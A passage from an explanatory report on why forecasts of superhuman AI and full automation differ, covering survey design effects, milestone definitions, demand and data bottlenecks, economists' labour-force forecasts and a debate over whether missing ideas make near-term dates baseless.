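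The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about particular ones, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and had people name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Different people answered the two questions, so hardly anyone had to notice the conflict between the answers.

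The wording also affected the answers for each milestone. AI Impacts asked some people how likely success was by a given year, and others in what year the chance would reach a given level. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years. The 2116 figure is therefore weak evidence that researchers expect to wait 90 years, and quoting it without the 2047 figure would be misleading.

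Both dates are also outdated. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and the median date for machines being able to do every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large survey of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is newer, but it is smaller and more varied, so comparing the two can't show how much AI researchers have changed their minds.

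### Why the dates differ

Some forecasts differ only because they are about different milestones. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years but expects full automation around 2040, and the two forecasts are compatible because the events are different. The choice of milestone also affects the dates from Metaculus, whose question includes a robot requirement, and AI Impacts, which asked two questions.

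A second disagreement is about bottlenecks outside AI research. Tadepalli thinks a lack of data from other fields could hold up the step from a SAR to TED-AI. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) sees demand as the bottleneck, because the boom depends on how much more computation people buy as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and they buy three times as much, spending rises by 50% and companies can afford more data centres. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter and the boom ends. Quiggin finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform coding and mathematics, leave many other fields largely unaffected and lose investors most of their money, but says "no one can tell for sure".

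Demand has been strong so far. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Quiggin's argument is therefore a reason to expect a slowdown at some point, but it doesn't imply a particular date for superhuman AI.

Economists also expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than the technology. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and academic co-authors surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the economists' median forecast, assuming rapid AI progress, was that 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. This is compatible with an early date for TED-AI, since people may keep jobs that machines could do, but it is hard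 to reconcile with a Singularity that changes everything within a few years.

The last disagreement is about missing ideas. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, quoted in Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), argues that nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than people, because nobody knows how to build such a thing. She therefore calls predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless. Häggström objects that the same reasoning would have wrongly dismissed a prediction that the Riemann hypothesis would soon be proved. In October 2026 nobody could have specified the steps of a proof, yet Levent Alpöge and Claude had one by mid-November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Hattiangadi's argument is a fair reason to distrust a precise date, but it can't show that the date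 is far away, and she doesn't offer a date herself.

None of the long forecasts above is explicitly based on missing ideas. The six dates of 2040 or later are Erdil's 2040, Quiggin's 20 years, the panel's 2047 and 2050, and the surveyed researchers' 2047 and 2116. Erdil's date is for full automation, and Quiggin's doubts are about demand. The other four are medians of groups whose members have different reasons for their dates. Missing ideas probably matter a good deal in those groups, since most respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, but nobody has measured how many years missing ideas add to the medians. Forecasters who do base their dates on a missing idea, such as Sutskever and Byrnes, give ranges that begin around 2030 and end by about 2050.
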